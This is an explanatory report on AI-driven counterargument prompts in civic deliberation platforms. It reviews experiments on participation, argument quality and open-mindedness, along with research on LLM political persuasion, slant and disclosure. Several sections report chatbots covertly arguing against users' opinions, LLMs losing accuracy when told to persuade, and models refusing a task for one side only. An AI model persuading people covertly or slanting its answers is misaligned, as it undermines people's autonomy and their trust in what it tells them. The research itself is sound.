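Experiments with counterargument prompts have measured four outcomes, and a prompt can improve one without improving the others. Activity is how much people write. Perceived quality is how good participants think the discussion is, and measured quality is how good someone else judges their arguments to be. Lasting open-mindedness is a willingness to consider opposing views that continues after the prompts stop.

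### The adhocracy+ field experiment

The trial closest to Jonas's situation took place in Germany in July 2024. Behrendt and colleagues tested both of their adhocracy+ modules (the pop-up that recommends a comment and the highlighting of "top comments") on 1,356 people from a market research panel. Participants were 52 years old on average, and 47% were women. They joined a simulated citizens' assembly and spent ten days discussing in small groups either whether Germany should permit active euthanasia or whether it should restrict the sale of alcohol.

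The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the platform. One version invited people to reply to a comment that the software had classified as opposing their view. Another gave the same invitation with a randomly chosen comment. Two versions highlighted three top comments, chosen by AQuA quality score in one and at random in the other. The fifth had none of these features.

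The table compares the two versions that recommended comments with the version that had no added features. Apart from the number of comments, the figures are average survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Opposing comments | Random comments | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 289 | 276 | 262 |
| Comments per person | 12.71 | 12.98 | 9.16 |
| Perceived reciprocity | 5.64 | 5.41 | 4.97 |
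| Perceived diversity of opinion | 6.03 | 5.89 | 5.74 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 5.98 | 5.89 | 5.63 |
| Satisfaction with the platform | 6.08 | 6.11 | 6.15 |
| Feeling that the platform threatened one's freedom | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.37 |

People who received prompts wrote about 40% more comments than those who didn't, and they were more likely to say that participants responded to each other. Both differences were statistically significant. The prompts didn't significantly affect people's satisfaction with the platform or their feeling that it threatened their freedom. This is encouraging for a city that worries about annoying its residents, although members of a survey panel may be more patient with pop-ups than busy residents.

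Behrendt and colleagues describe most of the effects as very small. Participants differed so much in how often they wrote that the version they used explains only about 2% of the variation in the number of comments. It explains about 5% of the variation in perceived reciprocity. The analysis treats participants as independent, even though members of a group read and answered one another's comments. One active group can raise several people's totals at once, so the results are somewhat less certain than the significance tests suggest.

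### Why the random comments matter

Most of the benefit of counterargument prompts may come from being invited to reply at all. People invited to answer a random comment wrote 3.82 more comments, while those invited to answer an opposing one wrote 3.55 more. Perceived reciprocity rose by 0.44 points with random comments and 0.67 with opposing ones, so about two thirds of the gain appeared without selecting comments by stance.

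Part of the increase in activity may be automatic, because each reply to a pop-up counts as a comment. The published averages don't separate these replies from other comments, so they don't show whether the prompts made people more active in the rest of the debate.

The trial also compared mostly opposing comments with a random mix, rather than with neutral ones. In an evenly divided debate, about half of the randomly chosen comments would oppose the reader's view, compared with roughly three quarters of those the classifier selected. If people had checked the selected comments by hand, the two conditions might have differed more.

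The statistical tests also leave some doubt. Behrendt and colleagues compared all the versions with each other and applied a strict correction for the number of comparisons. On these tests, opposing and random comments did not differ significantly in any of the outcomes above. The researchers add that some differences in favour of the AI-selected comments were significant in planned contrasts, which test only a few specific comparisons. But planned contrasts require hypotheses formed beforehand, and this exploratory study had none. The advantage of opposing comments therefore still needs to be tested in another trial.

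That trial should include two more versions. One would display an opposing comment without asking for a reply, and the other would ask people to reply to any comment they chose. These would show whether the effect comes from the invitation, the choice of comment or the combination. Until then, a city that mainly wants residents to answer each other can invite them to reply to random comments, which doesn't require storing anyone's political opinions.

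Encouraging replies can also attract hostile ones. Enríquez and colleagues note that the platform deliberation.io, like Polis, switches off direct replies for this reason. Behrendt and colleagues reported perceived civility only for the versions with top comments, so it is unclear from the published results whether the additional replies were friendly or angry.

### Highlighted comments made no clear difference

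The other module, which highlighted top comments, produced no significant improvement in anything participants reported. Participants wrote an average of 9.40 comments with AI-selected top comments, 9.58 with randomly selected ones and 9.16 with none. In the same order, ratings out of 7 were 6.84, 6.83 and 6.77 for civility, and 5.67, 5.49 and 5.51 for rationality. Participants noticed the highlighting, so lack of attention doesn't explain the result. However, civility ratings were already near the maximum, and a trial on an angrier debate might find a larger effect.

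The group sizes in the published table for this module (289, 276 and 262) add up to 827, but the table gives a total of 791. The total is probably correct, because if 565 of the 1,356 participants received recommended comments, 791 remain for the other three versions. The table for the recommended comments lists the same group sizes, so someone seems to have copied them from one table to the other. The averages are so similar that the error hardly affects the conclusion, but it matters to anyone recalculating the results.

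Participants may also fail to notice real changes in quality. Behrendt and colleagues have begun to analyse the comments themselves. Their preliminary results suggest that the euthanasia discussions with highlighted comments were of higher quality than the other versions, whether the highlighted comments were chosen by the AI or at random.

### Prompts that ask people to reflect

Other experiments try to improve a comment before its author posts it. Yeo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Help Me Reflect*, asked people to write one comment about violent video games and youth violence. Three groups could open LLM-written prompts. The first group got "personas", which were short opinions from fictional people with an age and an occupation. The second got stories, and the third got questions about their own past experiences. A control group had no prompts. Two coders rated the comments of 117 participants.

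| | No prompt | Personas | Stories | Questions about one's past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that present more than one side | 24% | 70% | 54% | 30% |
| Themes per comment | 2.55 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Level of justification (0 to 3) | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.43 | 2.00 |

Personas and stories made people significantly more likely to present both sides. Questions about the past added more themes and personal experience to the comments, but did not make them more balanced. This supports the worry that people can't think of an objection they have never heard. None of the prompts significantly improved justification compared with the control group.

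It is less clear that the personas made anyone think harder. A comment counts as two-sided even if its author just copied a persona's argument. Each group also had only about 30 people, so the 46-point gap between personas and no prompt has a margin of error of about 23 points. Because each person wrote only one comment, the experiment didn't test how the prompts affect a discussion.

*Enhancing Deliberativeness* (Yeo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 200 people, presented personas and stories as text, images, video or audio. People who watched video personas gave an average of 3.60 arguments, compared with 2.32 for those who read text. Every group received a prompt, so the experiment compares only formats. Of the people who read text personas, 28% wrote two-sided comments, compared with 70% in 2024. This casts some doubt on the earlier result, and organisers may see a smaller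 effect than in 2024. The drop could have several causes, because the experiments used different language models and had only 25 to 30 people per group.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test of reflection before a discussion. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities, then had them discuss a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police, in 391 text chats of three people each. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot, instructed to stay neutral, that asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

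An LLM scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which covers reasons, respect, engagement and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.31. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here, about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The advantage over writing alone was similar, at 0.27.

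The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, with an effect size of 0.38 compared with the video. In groups that began on the same side, all three kinds of preparation led to similar scores. This makes sense, because imagining an opponent is of little use when nobody in the group disagrees. This is another reason for the German city to put supporters and opponents in the same discussion.

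The same LLM ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the style of argument the chatbot encouraged. The researchers compared the scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, and they report high agreement. A full set of human ratings would still be more convincing.

Writing alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did (effect size 0.14). People who explain their view when nobody questions it may mainly find more reasons to keep it. A platform that asks Jonas to "explain your position" before he has read anything could make him more certain, even if it also asks him to imagine the other side.

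### Bots that add missing arguments

A prompt can also go to the whole group. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and planned analyses they published in advance. Groups of four or five people chatted for ten minutes about whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts. It picked a missing argument at random and asked the group, using the words "Have you considered", whether they had thought of it, then added a short explanation. The argument could support either side, as in the Stanford platform's nudges.

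In the experiment with 1,786 people, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. In the other experiment, with 2,611 people, the average rose from 15.4 to between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented the bot. The effects on individual participants were small (0.24 and 0.11). The researchers counted responses to the bot's argument as well as new arguments, so part of the increase may come from people taking up what the bot had just said.

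Labelling the bot as AI did not significantly change the number of arguments. The bot's role seemed to matter more, since without the label it had a larger effect as a "moderator" than as an ordinary participant. A city can therefore disclose that a prompt comes from software without expecting fewer arguments.

The bot didn't make participation more equal. Unexpectedly, people in most of the groups with a bot in the larger experiment found the discussion less representative of different views, even though more arguments had come up, and felt they had less opportunity to take part. The smaller experiment also suggested that the bot made discussions feel less representative, but found no clear effect on the opportunity to take part. Possible reasons are that three interruptions in ten minutes are a lot, and that people may not feel represented by a view that nobody in the room holds. Because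 measured variety improved while perceived quality fell, an organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the bot's effect.

### Chatbots that argue the other side

A chatbot can argue against users' views or ask users to argue against their own views. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, compared these methods in a preregistered experiment with 527 Americans, of whom 469 talked to a chatbot and 58 wrote essays without one. Some chatbot users defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The researchers invited participants back after 14 days for another session on a different topic.

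People who defended their own view to a chatbot showed a greater immediate reduction in affective polarization than people who argued against their own view (effect size 0.21). Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other one. The opinions of those who defended their view also moved more towards the other side (0.20). Classroom research had suggested instead that people benefit most from arguing against themselves. Defending a view to the chatbot resembles what Jonas does when he states his opinion and then reads a counterargument.

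When people defended their own view, using the chatbot gave them a much better understanding of the other side's perspective in the moment than writing an essay did (0.74). When they argued against their own view, the chatbot gave them a worse understanding than an essay did (0.53). They may have been too busy answering the chatbot to imagine holding the unfamiliar position, whereas an essay allows time for this. The essay groups were small, so these figures are imprecise.

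When the researchers combined both tasks, people who used the chatbot did not become less polarized than those who wrote essays. Among people who defended their own view, chatbot users lost some support for democratic norms compared with essay writers (0.35). Warmer feelings towards opponents don't necessarily make people more committed to democratic norms.

Among people who argued against their own view, a collaborative discussion reduced affective polarization more than a debate with a winner did (effect size 0.26). For people who defended their own view, the choice between the two made no significant difference to this outcome. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) cites a study by Tanprasert and colleagues that points to a risk in combative prompts. In that study, a persuasive chatbot encouraged self-reflection, while a quarrelsome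 one led users to strengthen their own counterarguments.

### When opposing views harden opinions

The best-known warning against counterarguments comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group money to follow an automated account for a month. The account showed them messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans in this group became substantially more conservative. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reports that the shift among Democrats was not statistically significant.

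Later studies suggest that such hardening is not the usual result. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, paid people to read highly partisan news from their opponents and found few such "boomerang effects". *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that news from the other side reduced affective polarization in a two-month experiment on Facebook.

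Showing people more opposing content can also have no measurable effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. The researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third, so users saw more from the other side. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including affective polarization and how extreme people's opinions were.

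These studies used different platforms, materials and measures, so none is an exact replication of the 2018 experiment. *Radicalization Kinetics* offers a mathematical model that could reconcile their results. In the model, more contact reduces divisions if people tend to move towards the views they encounter, and deepens them if people tend to move away. The model doesn't establish which tendency a real group will have, but several conditions could influence it.

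The source of the message is a likely explanation. The systematic review notes that the Facebook experiment used news outlets, whereas the Twitter experiment used opinion leaders. Voters may see a party politician as an opponent trying to win, whatever the argument. Jonas has less reason to treat Leyla's comment as an attack, because she is a neighbour with a shop on the street.

Hostility probably matters too. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment in which researchers changed only how many posts expressing partisan hostility 1,256 people saw. This affected their feelings about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new rankings on 9,386 social media users and found a reduction in polarization, but it combined different changes, so the overall result doesn't isolate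 the effect of opposing views.

Group identity can turn disagreement into a contest. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* suggests that people in opposed groups may enjoy provoking each other and take the other side's disapproval as praise. A dispute over a shopping street usually involves less of this than a national election, though that can change if political parties make it a campaign issue.

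The effect of an opposing view may also depend on what the platform asks people to do with it. Someone can scroll past a politician's message without understanding it, but a prompt can ask them where both sides might agree. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI system proposed consensus statements and then suggested points for the next round of discussion. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views, so strong opinions alone don't prevent an intervention from working.

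None of these experiments varied source, hostility, identity and task separately, so this explanation remains partly a guess. It is still a reason to prefer civil comments from other residents to statements by party politicians, and to ask people to understand an opposing view rather than argue against it. The adhocracy+ trial comes close to this design, but its published results cover only participation and people's impressions, not whether anyone's opinion hardened.

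### How long researchers have followed the effects

The experiments with prompts and chatbots cover the four outcomes very unevenly.

| Outcome | Typical measure | Longest period | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Comments per person | 10 days | Comments written without a prompt |
| Perceived quality | Survey ratings of reciprocity or representativeness | 10 days | Ratings after months of use |
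| Measured quality of argument | Coding of comments or transcripts | One comment or one short discussion | Full results from a real consultation |
| Lasting open-mindedness | Surveys on taking other people's perspectives | About two weeks | Behaviour after the prompts have stopped |

The short periods matter because effects can fade within a single session. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of their reasons before the group discussion than people who had written alone. After the discussion, most differences between the three kinds of preparation had disappeared. The chatbot users still reported slightly more empathy than those who had written alone, but not significantly more than those who had watched the video. The researchers suspect that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of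 discussion early, and that the others caught up during the discussion itself.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing lasting open-mindedness, because they measured people's general tendency to take other perspectives at the start and end of both sessions. Neither the people who defended their own view nor those who argued against it showed a significant overall change. Those who argued against their own view improved slightly during the two weeks between sessions, with an effect size of 0.17. This might be a delayed benefit, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison group without a chatbot had only ten people.

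A questionnaire also can't show how someone behaves in their next argument, and none of these experiments included a later debate without prompts. Researchers could add one to a trial like the one on adhocracy+ at fairly low cost, since they already have the participants and the platform. The John Templeton Foundation is funding randomised trials on how AI agents in online discussions affect open-mindedness, which may help to show how people argue later without prompts if the researchers follow them for long enough.

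## Protecting participants' freedom to make up their own minds

A counterargument prompt can improve a discussion and still be objectionable if it changes people's opinions in ways they can't see or resist. Autonomy here means being able to notice, understand, refuse and answer an influence on one's judgement. Jonas notices the influence if he realises that the prompt is meant to make him consider something. He understands it if he knows whose argument it is and why he received it. He can refuse it if he can close the prompt without losing anything, and he can answer it if someone will read his reply.

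Surveys about how free people feel can identify annoying prompts, but they can't show that a prompt respects autonomy. People in the adhocracy+ trial hardly felt that the prompts threatened their freedom, but people don't feel threatened by an influence they don't notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some Americans a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on one policy. On a five-point scale, these people rated their chatbot only 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than users of an ordinary chatbot rated theirs. Conversely, a prompt may irritate Jonas even though he knows what it is for and can close it with one click.

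### Are the prompts manipulative?

Critics can object that the platform shows Jonas one opposing comment out of forty, and he doesn't know how it chose that comment or which ones it passed over. Because the prompt is part of an official consultation, he may also take it as a hint about what a reasonable resident should think. If the city prompted only opponents of its plan, and did so at every visit, they would face steady pressure that supporters never felt. The city could do this without making a false statement, and no participant could discover the pattern because people see only their own prompts.

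Telling everyone about the prompts doesn't fully answer this criticism. Enríquez and colleagues hold that technology violates autonomy if it distorts the information people need, limits their options without their knowledge or pushes them towards particular conclusions. They add that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works.

Defenders of the prompts reply that people can choose only among the reasons they know. Without prompts, what Jonas reads depends on the order of the comments and on his own habits, and most people look for information that confirms what they already believe. A prompt adds a reason for him to consider without removing any others. He can still find Leyla's argument weak and say so in public.

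This reply is convincing only if the platform isn't designed to push Jonas towards either side. Suppose the software learned which comments most often turned opponents of the closure into supporters, and favoured those comments. It would still give people more reasons, but it would choose them to increase support for the closure. A platform should therefore never select or word prompts by how many minds they change. The same rule applies to routine testing, where an organiser can look for the wording that brings the most thoughtful replies but shouldn't look for the wording that changes the most minds.

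How serious the criticism is depends on the design of the prompt.

| | Opposing human comment | LLM-written rebuttal | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Clearly someone's opinion, though the selection is invisible | Clear only with a label, and a slant is hard to spot | People may not think of a question as an influence |
| Understand | The author's situation is often clear | Users rarely know the model's instructions | The full wording is visible and can be the same for all |
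| Refuse | Easy, if the prompt has a close button | Easy for one text, harder in a continuing chat | Easy to skip |
| Answer | The author can reply and may change their mind | A chatbot can reply, but nobody holds the view | There is no claim to dispute |

Participants need the most protection when a platform shows them a rebuttal written by an LLM. They need the least when it asks them a neutral question, provided the question really is neutral. When it shows them a resident's comment, the main safeguard is a fair and visible rule for selecting comments.

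### How far AI conversations shift opinions

LLMs can change political opinions considerably when people agree to talk to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

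The LLMs persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, but it made some of them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 16 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the experiments. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

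How far a chatbot can sway people also depends on their existing opinions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues. In one, over 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. Support for the candidates moved by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Many residents' opinions on a new street plan are probably more like opinions on the drugs proposal than opinions on presidential candidates.

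AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 people in Britain had the chance to sign real petitions. Talking to an LLM about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. Prompts in a consultation could therefore affect who speaks up even if they don't change people's opinions.

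The 2026 experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much weaker the effect can be in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some of these chatbots argued against the user's opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The effect size was 0.034, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation about the policy. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, answers shifted by 1 percentage point with everyday use and by 21 points with the open conversation.

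Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. But even among people whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was only 0.10.

### From a chatbot to a single prompt

A counterargument prompt is usually one short text that can't respond to objections, so experiments with single messages are the closest comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report, in the version of their study accepted by *Science*, that reading a 200-word LLM text moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, and that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of 9.7 points among 1,601 Americans who read one message.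 That study compared answers before and after reading but had no group that read nothing, so part of the shift may have had other causes.

Researchers disagree on how much conversation adds to persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A city therefore can't assume that an LLM-written prompt is harmless just because it isn't a chatbot.

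These effects would probably differ in size on a deliberation platform. The researchers had LLMs write texts to persuade, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that people seldom discuss. Jonas, however, knows the street because he cycles down it every day, and he can read other residents' replies to any argument the platform shows him. The instruction to persuade also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with LLMs moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but detected no effect when the models had no such instruction. None of these experiments tested comments by neighbours.

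Deliberation platforms are more worrying than everyday chatbots because everyone on them has come to discuss the subject, and the software can show all of them a prompt. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people with the secretly arguing chatbot never saw a mention of a basic income, because the subject seldom came up. If a deliberation platform follows its prompt with an offer to chat about the counterargument, the city has set up the kind of conversation that changed opinions most.

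If organisers still want LLM-written counterarguments, each text should contain only one or two claims that staff can check, because accuracy tended to fall as the models made more claims. A city shouldn't be seeking persuasive power over participants, and it loses little by not tailoring prompts to their age, job or past comments. In the British experiments, tailoring messages to personal information added only about 0.4 points on average.

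### Political slant in LLMs

An LLM can favour one side without anyone instructing it to. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models neutral questions on 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and compared the answers with a list of arguments for both sides. On nearly every measure, all eight gave more prominence to left-wing arguments on economic questions and to libertarian arguments on social ones. Libertarian arguments here are those that favour personal freedom over social control. Only nine topics had a clear economic left and right, and the test didn't include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

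These labels don't show which side an LLM would take on the shopping street. Closing it may please people on the left who want cleaner air and annoy libertarians who dislike restrictions on drivers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that most leaned libertarian and left on average, but the results depended strongly on the language, instructions and answer format. The same model could therefore show one slant when it challenges Jonas in German and another when it challenges Leyla in Turkish.

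Slant can affect a counterargument in three ways. The first is the choice of argument, which matters more when the text is short. With limits of 50 to 200 words, the models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test consistently kept only 13% to 22% of the listed arguments. If an LLM usually challenges supporters of the closure by raising lost parking spaces, an objection they can answer, and never mentions elderly customers, the case against it will look weaker than it is.

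Counterarguments can also differ in strength. The LLM might give one side a figure and an example but the other only a vague sentence, or refuse to argue for one side at all. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested how evenly models treat countries in political conflicts, found that some models refused a task for one country but not for the other.

Wording can favour one side even when the content is the same. "The air will be cleaner, but shops may lose customers" leaves a different impression from "Shops may lose customers, but the air will be cleaner". Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for such differences by giving models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. A score of 100% would mean that a model's tone and framing were balanced in every pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and the best of the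 widely used models they tested scored 47%. Extra training raised a small model's score from 21% to 62%, so developers can reduce the problem. However, another LLM judged the answers, and it may have missed biases that it shared.

### Checking the strength of both sides' arguments

A city can check whether an LLM is slanted on the city's own question before showing residents any text the model wrote. The city asks the model for 20 arguments in favour of the closure and 20 against, with the same instructions and length limit, and pairs them. It also asks committed campaigners on each side to write 20 arguments, and pairs those the same way. Staff correct factual errors and mix all the pairs together.

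Forty supporters and 40 opponents then choose the stronger argument in each pair. They can see which side an argument supports, but they don't know who wrote it. People tend to prefer arguments for their own side, so the city calculates the result for each group and averages the two. Otherwise, the larger group would decide. These results are invented:

| Authors of the pairs | Supporters who chose the argument for closure | Opponents who chose the argument for closure | Average |
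|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 82% | 46% | 64% |
| Campaigners | 74% | 30% | 52% |

The LLM's arguments for the closure win 12 percentage points more often than the campaigners' do, which suggests that the model is biased towards the closure. Without the campaigners' pairs, the city couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the closure had better arguments. If the campaigners' average had also been 64%, the model's result would probably just reflect the debate.

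Many judgements of the same 20 pairs provide less information than the same number of judgements of different pairs, because one unusually good argument affects every rater. The city should therefore calculate the margin of error from the variation between pairs. It should also run the check in each language and repeat it when the supplier changes the model.

Raters can't reveal which arguments the model leaves out. To find those, the city can ask the LLM for a single counterargument 50 times and count how often each objection appears. A rater's preference for an argument also doesn't prove that the argument persuades. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites research in which people's opinion of a message improved without a corresponding change in attitude. But the raters' check can expose a serious imbalance at little cost, and the side with the weaker texts can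 then help rewrite them.

### Do people stop looking for objections themselves?

People who regularly receive counterarguments may come to rely on the platform to find them. DemocracyNext points to emerging research on "cognitive debt", the idea that relying on AI may weaken people's reasoning, but considers the evidence incomplete. Most of that research is on people working alone, and a counterargument prompt does far less of a person's thinking for them than a chatbot that writes their essay.

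Many people also have little of this habit to begin with. In Yeo and colleagues' first experiment, only about a quarter of those who wrote without prompts presented more than one side. For the others, a prompt would mostly supply objections they wouldn't have looked for. The risk is greater for people who already look for objections, because they may come to think the platform's choice is enough. If Jonas reads one weak objection and assumes it is the other side's best, the prompt has made him more confident without good reason.

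The platform could reduce this risk by first asking Jonas what someone on the other side might say and then showing him Leyla's comment. He would do some of the thinking himself and find out what he had missed. The prompt could also mention that 39 other comments oppose the closure and link to them, so that he doesn't assume Leyla's comment represents them all.

Besides checking whether people keep the skill after the prompts end, the city can look for early signs of dependence while the prompts are running. It could switch them off on randomly chosen days and count how many opposing comments people open on their own, compared with people who never receive prompts. A fall over several weeks would be a warning if it were larger than the fall in the comparison group, since people also read less as a consultation goes on.

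### Comparing the safeguards

Opting in gives people the most control. It is the right choice for rebuttals written by an LLM, because users can't easily judge the LLM's instructions or slant. When the prompts show residents' comments instead, an easy way to switch the prompts off is enough.

A close button lets Jonas avoid replying or seeing the same prompt again, but by the time he clicks it, he has probably read the argument. The platform could solve this by first asking, "Would you like to see a comment from someone who disagrees?" Jonas could then decline before reading the argument. However, fewer people would see the counterarguments, and those who declined would probably include many of the people the organiser most wants to reach. A reasonable compromise is to ask first on sensitive subjects, such as euthanasia, and show the comment directly on less sensitive ones, such as parking.

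Explanations help most when they tell people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, believing that an AI rather than a human expert had written the message made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded people. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a study of 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. The warning explained that people can instruct LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs' answers may be one-sided. Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. A label such as "written by AI" may be legally required, but it isn't enough to protect people's judgement.

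The city should use warnings carefully, because they may also make people discount good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that telling people ChatGPT was biased towards the other party made it 28% less effective at correcting false beliefs. A city could even manipulate participants by attaching warnings only to arguments against its plan, which would unfairly weaken those arguments.

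For a resident's comment, a plain explanation is better: "You said you support the closure, so we picked this comment at random from 40 that oppose it. People who oppose the closure see comments that support it." The selection rule has to be simple enough for this explanation to be true. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the opacity of LLMs can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They recommend designing systems to be fair and monitoring whether they remain so. A random draw from a list that people have checked is much easier to explain and monitor than an LLM's choice.

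Treating all sides equally requires giving everyone the same chance of a prompt, the same wording and arguments of similar strength. Equal treatment can still change the overall result. Suppose 400 residents support the closure and 200 oppose it, and prompts change the minds of 3% of each group (invented figures). Twelve supporters and six opponents switch sides, leaving 394 in favour and 206 against. The minority gains because more people in the majority received prompts. If the city had prompted only opponents, the result would have been 406 to 194. The city should record opinions before the first prompt and at the end, and give the planning department both results.

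Limits on how often prompts appear prevent nagging, but their effect on persuasion is less certain. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose earlier chats offered more openings to raise the subject received over twice as many hidden arguments as people with few openings, but their opinions didn't shift any more. The first group still averaged fewer than two conversations containing these arguments, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from daily prompts. The platform should keep to one prompt per visit and stop prompting people who have closed several in a row.

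All these safeguards work only if the city follows them, and individual participants can't check whether it does. The city should therefore publish every prompt it used, the number of people on each side who saw each one, and the selection rule. Outsiders can then look for patterns that no participant could find from their own prompts alone.

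## Disclosure, consent and legal duties

A city that publishes its prompts lets outsiders check them afterwards, but residents need to know about the AI before they take part. However, some people lose interest when they learn that AI will help run the discussion.

### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this loss of interest an "AI penalty". In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read short descriptions of six online deliberation tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12. Three of the six, also chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality they expected, including whether the process would be fair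 and whether they would trust it.

When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share that expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. On the 7-point scales, interest fell by an average of 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. These drops, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, are small compared with the differences between people.

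A small average effect can still matter to an organiser. If registrations fell in the same proportion as interest, a city that would have attracted 600 residents would get about 506. But survey respondents can express interest without having to attend, so the real loss could be larger or smaller. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest measuring the loss with actual invitations.

The penalty was largest among people who see AI as a danger to society. For people who were average in other respects, interest fell by about 0.55 points if their concern was two points above average on the 7-point scale, but by only about 0.05 points if it was two points below. The penalty was smaller among people who expect AI to benefit society or who think it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who at least once showed no interest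 in an AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" that follows attitudes to AI instead of education or social background. They test whether the penalty varies with people's attitudes to AI and experience of it, but not whether it varies with education, age or gender, so it could also follow some of the old divides.

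Organisers of a mini-public can correct for the divide by asking everyone who accepts the invitation how they feel about AI, then drawing lots so that sceptics make up the same share of the group as of the population. Climate Assembly UK did something similar in 2020 with people's concern about climate change. An open consultation can't do this because it takes whoever turns up.

### Does it depend on the function?

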